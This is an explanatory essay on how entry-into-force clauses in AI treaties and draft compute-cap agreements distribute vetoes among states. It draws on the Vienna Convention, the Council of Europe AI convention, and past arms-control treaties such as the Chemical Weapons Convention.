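# Entry-into-force rules for AI treaties when a few states hold most of the capability

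## What an entry-into-force rule does

An entry-into-force rule is a clause, usually a sentence or two near the end of a treaty, that sets when the treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. Until then, states don't have to carry out its terms, even if their presidents have signed it and their parliaments have approved it. The rule can require a certain number of ratifications, ratification by particular states, or ratification by states that together hold a set share of something, such as emissions or computing power.

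The choice of entry-into-force rule matters more than usual for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), because the United States and China hold most of the frontier capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence and describes these two countries as the primary actors whose participation is key to any AI agreement. A rule that counts all states alike could bring such a treaty into force without either country, but requiring both to join would let either one block it.

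### From signature to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general law on entry into force. These rules are mostly defaults, which negotiators can replace with their own.

Signature normally comes first. In a modern multilateral treaty it is usually a "simple" signature, which declares that the government intends to take further steps but does not yet bind it to the treaty's obligations. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty says so. The United Nations' 2003 handbook on the final clauses of treaties describes this as rare in multilateral treaties and common in bilateral ones. A pact between only the United States and China would be bilateral.

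Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, and it usually follows domestic approval. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win that approval and pass any laws the treaty requires. Some states "accept" or "approve" a treaty instead, and a state that never signed can "accede" to it. These acts have the same legal effect as ratification, and entry-into-force clauses normally count them alike. "Ratification" is shorthand for all of them.

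Under article 16 of the Vienna Convention, a state's consent to a treaty ordinarily takes effect when it deposits a formal document, its instrument of ratification, with the depositary. A vote in parliament is therefore not enough for the state to count towards entry into force. The depositary is the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers, counts the ratifications and tells the states when the requirement for entry into force has been met. For large multilateral treaties, it is often the Secretary-General of the United Nations. For a treaty with few parties, it is usually the government on whose territory the treaty was signed, according to the *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, a guide from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO).

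Even then, the treaty normally enters into force only after a further thirty days to twelve months, which gives states time to finish their legislation. Under the Convention, a state that has consented to be bound is a "contracting state", whether or not the treaty is in force. It is also a "party" if the treaty is in force for it. A treaty one ratification short of its threshold may therefore have dozens of contracting states and no parties.

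Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text provides or that the negotiators agree on. If they have settled nothing, the default is that every negotiating state, meaning every state that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, must consent before the treaty binds any of them. The International Law Commission, the body of jurists that drafted the Convention, thought this was the only general presumption that existing practice justified, according to its commentary in the United Nations records of the Vienna conference. States have since mostly avoided the default. By 2003, according to the United Nations handbook, it had never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to get.

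Article 24 also gives an entry-into-force clause legal effect before the treaty itself is in force. The provisions on ratification, the depositary and entry into force apply from the day the negotiators adopt the text. A state that ratifies after the treaty has entered into force becomes a party on the date of its consent, unless the treaty sets another date.

### The types of rule

ITCILO's *Final provisions of Conventions* lists three things that drafters of labour treaties must set: the number of ratifications required, the members whose ratifications are necessary, and the interval before the treaty takes effect. The interval is rarely controversial. The types of rule differ in how they combine the first two, and a hypothetical AI agreement could use any of the clauses below.

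A *count threshold* requires a fixed number of ratifications, from whichever states they come:

> This Agreement shall enter into force ninety days after the twentieth State deposits its instrument of ratification.

Most multilateral treaties have a rule of this kind. The number of states required varies widely. A 1956 convention against slavery needed two, while the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. Drafters choose a large number to ensure broad acceptance, but it doesn't ensure that any particular state joins. Twenty states with no large data centres would satisfy the clause above.

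An uncommon variant lets states decide, after ratifying, whether the treaty should enter into force. The constitution of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization required eighty states to ratify, consult one another, and then notify the depositary that they agreed to its entry into force. Such a clause lets states see who else has ratified before they commit, and hold back if the important members are missing.

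A *named-state rule* requires ratification by particular states that the treaty identifies:

> This Agreement shall enter into force on the day on which both the United States of America and the People's Republic of China have deposited their instruments of ratification.

A *capability list* is a named-state rule whose names come from an objective test:

> This Agreement shall enter into force once every State listed in Annex A has deposited its instrument of ratification. Annex A lists each State that had a data centre of more than 100 megawatts on its territory on 1 January 2027.

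The 1996 test ban treaty is the best-known example of using an objective test to decide which states must ratify. Its list of 44 states is based on data about nuclear reactors. Such a test spares negotiators the embarrassment of picking out countries by name. It can also include states that nobody would have picked, and each of them must then ratify before the treaty can enter into force.

A *weighted threshold* is a matter of shares. The ratifying states must together hold a set part of a measured quantity:

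> This Agreement shall enter into force once States that together hold at least 75 per cent of the computing power recorded in Annex B have deposited their instruments of ratification.

The rule depends on its annex, which has to specify what is measured, on what date, from whose figures, and across which group of states. The 1987 ozone protocol did not define the quantity it measured, and the Secretary-General would not announce its entry into force until information from the parties confirmed that they had passed the threshold. Disputes over definitions would probably be worse for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, because states and companies have reasons to keep their holdings secret.

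A *two-part threshold* combines a number of ratifications with a share or with named states:

> This Agreement shall enter into force once at least twenty States have deposited their instruments of ratification, provided that those States together hold at least 75 per cent of the computing power recorded in Annex B.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a clause of this kind. Commodity agreements often go further and set a share for each side of the market. Under the International Cocoa Agreement of 2001, five exporting countries with 80 per cent of listed exports and importers with 60 per cent of listed imports had to join.

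### While the treaty waits

A signed treaty has some legal effect even before it meets its threshold for entry into force. Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has already ratified has the same duty while the treaty is pending, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

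This duty requires much less than compliance. Suppose a treaty will require states to declare their AI chips and put them under inspection. A signatory that scattered its chips among secret sites where inspectors could never find them would arguably breach article 18, but one that kept training large models in the open probably would not. A signatory can also end the duty by announcing that it will not join, as the United States did with the statute of the International Criminal Court. The duty is weak for states that have ratified too, because it lapses if entry into force is unduly delayed, and the Convention does not say how many years that means. The longer a demanding threshold delays a treaty, the stronger the argument that even its most willing supporters are no longer bound by the duty.

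Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The two leading AI powers could, for example, observe a cap on training runs from the day they sign, while other states are still ratifying. But unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end its provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

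Some treaties also allow provisional *entry into force*, which lets the states that are ready put the treaty into operation among themselves, with real obligations, before all its conditions are met. Commodity agreements have relied on this heavily. The United Nations handbook counted six successive cocoa agreements since 1972, five of which had never definitively entered into force. The 2001 agreement also missed its conditions, and in June 2003 the governments that had ratified it or were applying it provisionally met in London and decided to put it into operation among themselves that October. A treaty with a high threshold can therefore still take effect before meeting it, if the drafters have provided for this.

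### After entry into force

A treaty has to meet its entry-into-force threshold only once. Under article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because the number of parties later falls below that threshold, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If an AI agreement enters into force on its twentieth ratification and three states then withdraw, the other seventeen remain bound.

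Article 55 covers only the number of parties, not a shrinking share or the departure of a named state. But under article 42 a treaty can end only through its own provisions or those of the Convention, so the departure of a major power would not by itself end the treaty for the rest. They would have to withdraw, agree to terminate it, or establish one of the Convention's other, narrow grounds, such as a fundamental change of circumstances. Negotiators who want the participation of a few powers to be a *continuing* condition must therefore say so in a clause separate from the entry-into-force rule.

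### Two ways to fail

An agreement's key actors are the few states without which it cannot achieve its purpose. An entry-into-force rule can fail with respect to them in two ways.

An entry-into-force rule can fail by letting a treaty take effect without the states that hold most of the AI capability. The treaty is then valid law among its parties, but they cannot achieve its purpose. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A cap on AI training therefore restrains almost no one able to exceed it if the states with the large data centres have not ratified it. Rules that require only a set number of ratifications are the most exposed to this failure.

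The other risk is that the treaty never enters into force. While a key state refuses to ratify, or delays for decades, the treaty does not bind even the states that were willing to join. Named-state rules and high weighted thresholds carry this risk by design. According to the United Nations handbook, requiring the crucial states to join from the outset normally delays entry into force.

Treaties that require only a set number of states can also stall. A 1986 companion to the Vienna Convention, which covers treaties with international organisations, needs 35 states to join before it enters into force. By October 2026 it had 34. A dozen international organisations had also joined, but they did not count towards the 35.

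A treaty that enters into force without a key state is easier to repair than one that cannot enter into force until that state ratifies. In the first case, the missing state can still ratify later, though the existing parties bear the treaty's burdens in the meantime and may give up before it does. In the second, the key state has leverage over all the others, because its decision to ratify determines whether their ratifications take effect.

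### The veto test

A state has a veto when ratifications cannot reach the threshold without it. A named-state rule gives every state on the list a veto. A count threshold gives no single state a veto unless it requires every eligible state to ratify, as the default in article 24 in effect does. Under a weighted threshold, a state has a veto if the combined weight of all the other eligible states falls short of the threshold.

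Suppose the shares add up to 100 per cent and the clause requires at least *T* per cent. If a state with share *s* stays out, the others can assemble at most 100 − *s* per cent. The state therefore has a veto if 100 − *s* < *T*, or equivalently if *s* > 100 − *T*. A state whose share is exactly 100 − *T* has no veto, because the others can still reach *T*, but it would have one if the clause said "more than" instead of "at least".

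Take five states with shares of 45 (A), 30 (B), 12 (C), 8 (D) and 5 (E) per cent.

| Threshold | Share needed for a veto | States with a veto | Can A and B meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 50% | none | yes |
| 60% | more than 40% | A | yes |
| 75% | more than 25% | A, B | yes |
| 90% | more than 10% | A, B, C | no |

At a threshold of 50 per cent, the treaty can enter into force without A, the largest holder, since the other four states hold 55 per cent between them. At 60 per cent it needs A but not B, because A, C and E together hold 62. Drafters who regard A and B as the key actors, and want to give only those two a veto, must set the threshold above 70 and no higher than 88. At 70 or below, the treaty does not need B, and above 88 it also needs C, which can then demand concessions in return for joining.

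The Food Aid Convention of 1999 required governments with 75 per cent of the listed commitments to join before it entered into force. Measured in tonnes of wheat equivalent, the United States had pledged about 51 per cent of the total and the European Community with its member states about 27 per cent, so either could have prevented the threshold from being met by staying out. Canada, the next largest donor, had pledged under 9 per cent, too little to do the same.

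States that cannot block a treaty alone can sometimes do so together. In the example, none of C, D and E has a veto at a threshold of 80 per cent, but together they hold 25 per cent, more than the 20 per cent that can be missing, so the treaty cannot enter into force if all three stay out. A two-part threshold also lets states block by keeping the number of ratifications too low. If twenty ratifications are required, A and B would still need eighteen other states, even if they held nearly all of the measured quantity.

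The date on which shares are measured matters as much as the percentage required. If the treaty fixes the shares in an annex, the states that held vetoes at drafting keep them, even if a newcomer has since overtaken one of them. If it uses current shares, states can gain or lose vetoes before the treaty enters into force. For example, if B's share falls from 30 to 24 per cent, the other states could meet a 75 per cent threshold and bring the treaty into force without B, even though the drafters meant to make B's ratification essential.

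## What AI treaties and draft treaties say about entry into force

The first legally binding international treaty on AI opened for signature in September 2024. It needs only five ratifications to enter into force, but more than two years later it is still not in force. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for over a decade, and researchers have drafted treaties that would cap the training of AI models. One of these drafts could take effect with two ratifications, and another has no entry-into-force clause.

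### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), drew up the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law and opened it for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 30, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If the last ratification it needs arrived on 10 December 2026, for example, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

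Only the EU has ratified the convention so far, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In June the Council of Europe, whose Secretary General is the depositary, listed the EU as the only "party", although strictly speaking the convention has no parties until it is in force. In October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and no ratification besides the EU's.

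The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three Council members. All 27 EU countries are Council members, but none has signed in its own name, apparently because the EU acted for them. Of the other 19 members, 15 have signed. When a bloc ratifies as one, the required number of ratifications can be harder to reach, because the EU, for example, supplies one ratification where its members might have supplied 27.

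The four ratifications still needed could all come from countries with little AI capability. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino have all signed, and their ratifications would be enough. The United States has also signed, but the convention can enter into force without its ratification.

China can't sign the convention because signature is open only to Council members, the EU and the outside states that helped to draft the text. Under article 31, the Council's Committee of Ministers may invite other states to join, but only once the convention is in force and if all its parties agree. A low threshold for entry into force therefore means that China could be invited sooner. If the United States has ratified by then, it could block the invitation.

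Five ratifications is a reasonable number for what this convention does. Each party must make sure that its public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, address the risks from private companies' use of it, and give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights. People in Norway would benefit from Norway's compliance even if no large country joined. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It would put almost no limit on the training of frontier models even if both leading AI powers joined, so it loses little by starting without them.

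### A protocol on autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works through protocols, each of which deals with a type of weapon and binds only the states that consent to it. Under article 5, a protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent to be bound. These can be any twenty of the convention's more than 120 parties.

A protocol on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, would probably have little difficulty getting the twenty consents it needs to enter into force. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A month earlier, in a committee of the United Nations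 General Assembly, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Consent from one in eight of those states would be enough. The United States and Russia, which both want fewer limits on developing such weapons, could not prevent the protocol from entering into force, but it would not bind them.

Their power comes earlier, because the parties to the convention decide by consensus and one government can stop a text before any state can ratify it. At the November conference, most countries supported a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop" instead. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*,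 reported that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome.

The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for a group of government experts. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but the new timetable makes one unlikely before 2029. Even if the experts finish in 2028 and the parties adopt their text at once, twenty governments must still consent before the six-month wait begins.

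States that want to move faster could negotiate outside the convention, adopt a text by majority vote and write their own entry-into-force rule. They wouldn't need the agreement of the United States or Russia, but both would probably stay out of the treaty. It would then stop countries that mostly don't have autonomous weapons from acquiring them, but do nothing about the armed drones that, according to activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times, can strike targets independently and have already appeared in some conflicts.

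### Draft treaties to cap AI training

A cap on AI training is a harder case than the human rights convention because it depends on the states with the largest data centres. Miotti published one of the earliest full drafts of such a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), while working at the AI company Conjecture. The draft would prohibit any AI system whose development used more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. This limit is low by current standards, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many operations to develop.

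Under article XIII, the treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, whichever two states ratify. This would work very well if the United States and China ratified first, because the cap would bind them both within about two months, without waiting for other states. But two countries that have never trained a large model could also bring the treaty into force. They would give up almost nothing, and the treaty would then restrain no one able to exceed the cap.

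A low threshold makes more sense for other parts of Miotti's draft. The parties must set up a hotline, test plans for halting dangerous AI development in an emergency, and negotiate in good faith to create an international agency that would verify compliance. A few willing states could usefully begin all of this work. The parties would also meet every year to review the cap, so the first states to join could influence its level before the major AI powers joined.

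In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, sets out a much more detailed agreement. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require international monitoring of every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

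Under the draft, parties have 120 days from entry into force to move their clusters to declared sites and register them, and they hold a review conference after three years. Yet none of its fifteen articles sets the conditions for entry into force. Its authors call the text an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law, so they probably did not intend the consequences of this omission.

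If governments adopted this text unchanged and agreed nothing else about entry into force, the default in article 24 of the Vienna Convention would apply, so every negotiating state would have to consent. The effect would depend on which states had negotiated the treaty. If only the United States and China had done so, the default would work like a named-state rule that listed them both. If the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council had negotiated it, Russia, France and the United Kingdom could each block it too. At a conference of all 193 United Nations members, any government that took part in adopting the text could keep the treaty from ever entering into force, even though the draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors.

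### What a missing clause would have to settle

Other provisions of the website's draft make the choice of entry-into-force rule matter more than it would for an ordinary treaty. They also suggest what a suitable clause would need to cover.

The draft's Executive Council, which approves inspections of suspected sites, has fifteen members and a quorum of two-thirds. If each party can fill only one seat, the council cannot meet until the treaty has at least ten parties. A clause like Miotti's, which requires only two ratifications, would therefore put the obligations into effect with no body able to approve an inspection.

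The draft also generally bars parties from selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. This gives other countries a strong reason to join if the first parties include the main producers of chips and equipment. But twenty ratifications would bring the ban into effect even without those producers, and it would then be ineffective and give other countries almost no reason to join.

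The terms for leaving also differ a great deal from one text to another:

| Text | Condition for entry into force | Notice for withdrawal | What a state must do to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | five ratifications, three by members | three to four months | notify the depositary |
| Miotti's draft | two ratifications | six months | explain which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |
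| If Anyone Builds It draft | none stated | twelve months | cite such events, and give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

A government that regretted ratifying the Council of Europe convention could leave within four months. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a government bound while its rivals stayed outside could leave only by surrendering or disabling the hardware it would need to catch up with them. Few governments would take that risk by ratifying first. Because this draft has the harshest terms for leaving, it most needs a demanding condition for entry into force. A rule that names the rivals would remove the risk, because no ratification would take effect until theirs had arrived.

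Amendments create a similar problem. The Executive Council can change technical limits, such as the size of a permitted training run, by majority vote, but changes to the main articles need the acceptance of every party. If the treaty entered into force among thirty states and the United States then asked for a different voting procedure as a condition of joining, any one of the thirty could block the change. Starting without a key actor is normally easier to correct later than waiting for it, but that advantage is much smaller when each of the first members can block changes to the text.

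### Who governs the agreement

The two proposals from MIRI's circle give the major powers very different roles, which affects which entry-into-force rule would suit each proposal. The website's draft gives five of the fifteen council seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the other ten to elected members from different regions. Each member has one vote, and most decisions, including approval of an inspection, need a simple majority. The United States and China would have two of the fifteen votes, so the other members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre even if both countries objected.

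In a November 2025 report from MIRI's technical governance team, Scher and colleagues instead propose an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Others with significant power or leverage over AI development may join later. A majority of two is both members, so neither country could outvote the other. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of where power lies, and argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve changes.

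Drafters could base a named-state rule on either council by requiring every permanent or founding member to ratify. With the two-member council, this would give a veto to the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place. With the fifteen-member council, it would also give one to France, Russia and the United Kingdom, whose permanent Security Council seats date from 1945 and don't reflect AI capability. The larger group might make the agreement look more legitimate, but any of those three could delay a cap on American and Chinese training runs, perhaps to win concessions in an unrelated dispute.

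A seat on the council could also replace a veto over entry into force. A major power that knows it will share control of inspections and amendments has less reason to insist that the treaty can't take effect without its ratification. But if the council can outvote that power, as in the website's draft, it has more reason to delay ratifying until it has negotiated better terms.

### Starting with two powers or with many

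The case for starting with the United States and China depends on how quickly others could catch up. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years, so a bilateral agreement would give much more time than a unilateral pause. That time could run out before a treaty requiring dozens of ratifications entered into force.

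They also expect the two powers to get nearly every other country to join. Countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused could face economic sanctions. They think a coalition that both powers led and took seriously could suppress any AI development outside it.

The catch-up times are rough estimates from a comparison of models in 2025. The claim that other states would follow is weaker still, because it is a forecast about diplomacy and the report offers little direct evidence for it. It also depends on the United States and China wanting such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The United States opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, which are a different technology, but this is still a reason to doubt that a treaty requiring its ratification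 would enter into force soon.

The website's draft also raises a worry about coercion, because it would allow parties to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware in countries that have not joined, as a last resort against the development of superintelligence. This provision could not legally bind those countries, and it would have little practical effect if only a few small states were parties, but it would matter a great deal once the United States and China joined. Countries that had no part in writing the agreement might see it as a threat from the two powers and join out of fear, if they join at all.

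Some advocates point to the number of states that are already willing and argue that this majority should be able to begin without the major powers. They see waiting for those powers as the main cause of delay. After the November conference on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act on the call from 163 states for negotiations, A News reported. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

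Similar appeals exist for advanced AI in general. Miotti opens his treaty to all states from the first day and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who argues that everyone faces the same existential threat, so they should be able to cooperate against it. Guterres has supported an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Council of Europe convention had mostly European drafters, but its stated aim is a globally applicable framework, and it encourages its parties to help non-parties act consistently with it and join.

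The strength of this argument depends on what the agreement restricts. Willing states can protect their own citizens' rights, or renounce a weapon, whatever others do. But under a training cap, they would give up a capability that the holdouts kept developing. A middle-ranking AI power such as France would put itself at a real disadvantage by joining early, and the danger the cap is meant to prevent would remain almost as great. The broad approach could still work if early members put effective pressure on the leading powers, but the talks on autonomous weapons are not encouraging. After more than a decade of talks, Russia and the United States still have not accepted binding limits, even though most governments support them.

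The two camps disagree more about the order of joining than about the final membership. Scher and colleagues want every country in the agreement eventually, because a halt that leaves one capable developer outside will fail. An entry-into-force clause could serve both aims by requiring ratification only by the United States and China while letting any state ratify from the first day. Once both powers had ratified, the treaty would take effect for every state that had done so. The drawback is that either power could block the treaty for all the others by not ratifying.

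Splitting the agreement would reduce that drawback. The If Anyone Builds It draft says that several treaties would probably cover its different parts in practice, just as separate treaties created the International Atomic Energy Agency and the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. A treaty that set up a hotline, a register of large chip clusters and a corps of inspectors could enter into force with any ten or twenty states, while the cap on training would take effect only once the United States and China had joined.

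## Arms control treaties that counted ratifications

Several major arms control treaties were designed to enter into force once a set number of states had ratified them, regardless of which states those were. The results varied widely, and the size of the threshold doesn't explain the differences. Of the four treaties below, the one with the highest threshold brought in the states that mattered most, while the one with the lowest never entered into force.

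| Treaty | Ratifications required | Opened for signature | In force | Largest holders of the weapon at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva arms traffic convention | 14 | June 1925 | never | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | January 1993 | April 1997 | United States in, Russia out until December |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 40 | December 1997 | March 1999 | United States, Russia and China out |
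| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 | September 2017 | January 2021 | all nine nuclear-armed states out |

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires its parties to destroy any they have. No earlier disarmament treaty was as comprehensive, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Under the entry-into-force clause, given in the US State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force*, the convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature.

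The two-year minimum did not matter in the end, because ratifications came in slowly. By July 1996, three and a half years after the signing in Paris, 58 states had ratified, a British minister reported in Hansard (1996), the record of parliamentary debates. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali welcomed it in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Marks Coming into Force of Convention Against Chemical Weapons* (1996). Despite that title, the convention would not enter into force until 29 April 1997, 180 days after Hungary's deposit.

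Neither the United States nor Russia had ratified by then, but the convention would now enter into force whether or not they did. They were the only states that openly possessed chemical weapons, and both governments fully supported the convention, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996).

US ratification needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate had scheduled a vote for September 1996, but the White House withdrew the treaty on the day of the vote, as Senator Jesse Helms later recalled in the Congressional Record. A presidential election was two months away, and the Republican candidate, Bob Dole, opposed the convention. The Senate also had no deadline to act, because fewer than 65 states had deposited their ratifications.

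By April 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention had the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had used a series of hearings to discredit the convention, and the day before the vote the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) claimed that opinion had turned against it. The same day Dole, by then retired, announced that he now supported it. President Bill Clinton wrote to Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, promising to withdraw from the convention if it led to the spread of chemical weapons. The Independent credited this letter with winning Lott over.

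The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. All the Democrats voted in favour and the Republicans split, according to the Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1997). The United States deposited its ratification the next day, four days before the convention entered into force. Russia ratified on 5 November 1997 and became a party a month later.

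### What latecomers stood to lose

Entry into force mattered to the two possessors because the parties would immediately begin making decisions without the states that had not ratified. Their first conference opened on 6 May 1997 and lasted less than three weeks. It elected the 41-member Executive Council, approved a budget and settled many of the inspection rules. Only parties could vote or hold council seats, and only their citizens could work as inspectors.

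Under Article XXI, the convention took effect for a state that ratified after 29 April on the thirtieth day after its deposit. If the United States had deposited its ratification on 30 April, it would have become a party on 30 May, after the conference had ended. It would have had no vote on how inspectors were to visit its large stockpile and large chemical industry.

The convention also bars parties from supplying non-parties with warfare agents or their closest precursors, and from April 2000 the ban extended to a second list of chemicals, some with ordinary industrial uses. For a third list, exporters need a certificate that the buyer will not use the chemicals for weapons. The American chemical industry lobbied hard for ratification and warned that staying out could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales.

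These trade limits threatened American companies because Germany, Japan, France and Britain, all large chemical producers, had already ratified. The 65-state rule did not require large producers to ratify, so 65 states with no chemical industry could have brought the same restrictions into force with little effect on American companies. The ban on chip sales in the If Anyone Builds It draft has the same weakness.

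Ratifications sped up once the date was fixed. The first 65 took about 45 months. The total was 87 by late April 1997, according to the Arms Control Association, so another 22 states had ratified in the final six months, at more than twice the earlier rate. China deposited its ratification on the same day as the United States.

### Other explanations for the two ratifications

The deadline explains the timing of the Senate vote better than its success. The United States was giving up chemical weapons anyway, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985. It therefore lost little military power by ratifying, and ratification put other countries under the same ban. Clinton's first argument after the vote, quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997), was that American troops would be less likely to face such weapons.

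The administration also won votes with concessions. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval, and Dole said that the improvements agreed since the previous year had changed his mind. Lott, according to the Arms Control Association, instead cited the credibility of commitments made by two presidents, one from each party. The election may also explain the timing, because by April it was over and Dole, Clinton's opponent, had become an ally. The evidence doesn't clearly separate the effect of the deadline from that of the election.

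Russia's ratification is harder to explain by the deadline, because Russia missed the deadline, lost its vote at the first conference, and still took six more months to ratify. Its main difficulty was money. It had the world's largest declared stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes, and could not afford to destroy it without foreign help. Western governments offered some help, and American ratification meant that Russia would not be disarming alone. Being outside the treaty probably added to the pressure, but it cannot have been decisive by itself.

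Both possessors eventually destroyed their declared stockpiles, as the convention required. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, each years after the original deadline. A count threshold worked here with governments that had helped write the treaty and wanted to join. It only had to give them a reason to stop delaying, which is much easier than persuading a government that doesn't want the treaty.

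### Ratifying only if rivals do

The United States nearly made its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention depend on other countries. The resolution before the Senate in April 1997 would have barred the president from depositing the ratification until Russia had ratified. Another condition would have made him wait for China, Iran, North Korea and several other states suspected of having chemical weapons to ratify too. The Senate removed both conditions before the final vote. North Korea has still not joined the convention, so the second condition would have kept the United States out to this day.

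Governments set a minimum number of ratifications for the Geneva arms traffic convention of 17 June 1925, which would have required government licences for arms exports and the publication of figures on the trade. The text is in the Qatar Digital Library's *Arms Traffic Convention*. Under article 41, once fourteen powers had ratified, France, as depositary, would formally record the ratifications and notify the signatories. The convention would enter into force four months later. If withdrawals later left fewer than fourteen parties, article 38 gave those remaining a year in which they could leave early.

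Ratification by any fourteen powers would bring the treaty into force, but Britain, a major exporter, did not want to restrict its own arms industry while its competitors sold freely. In 1926 it proposed to eleven governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, that the arms-producing states all ratify at the same time. The replies showed no immediate prospect of this, according to Hansard (1926). Two years later Foreign Secretary Austen Chamberlain was still waiting. Hansard (1929) reports that at the end of 1929 France and the Netherlands were the only arms producers known to have ratified.

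Britain then ratified on condition that nine other states did too: Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden and the United States. France, Denmark, Sweden and Australia also made their acceptance depend on other powers. Of the twelve states listed in Hansard (1931) as having ratified or acceded, only China, Egypt, Liberia, the Netherlands, Spain and Venezuela had done so unconditionally. Poland had accepted the convention but suspended two of its articles.

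When a member of parliament asked how many more ratifications the convention needed to enter into force, Foreign Secretary Arthur Henderson replied that the conditions made the question impossible to answer, according to Hansard. The British government was also inconsistent about France, since a junior minister had earlier described the French ratification as unconditional.

In June 1934 the US Senate approved the convention with a reservation containing a similar list. The reservation, which Secretary of State Cordell Hull quoted in *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)*, kept the convention from taking effect for the United States until it was in force for Belgium, the British Empire, Czechoslovakia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and the Soviet Union. Only six states were on both the British and the American lists. To satisfy both, twelve particular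 powers had to join, including Britain and the United States. The treaty's text required a set number of ratifications, but for these two governments its entry into force now depended on a list of named states that nobody had negotiated.

The two conditions also nearly blocked each other. Britain's ratification would take effect only after the United States had ratified, and the American ratification would take effect only after the convention was in force for the British Empire. Unless Britain accepted a conditional American ratification, each government would have been waiting for the other.

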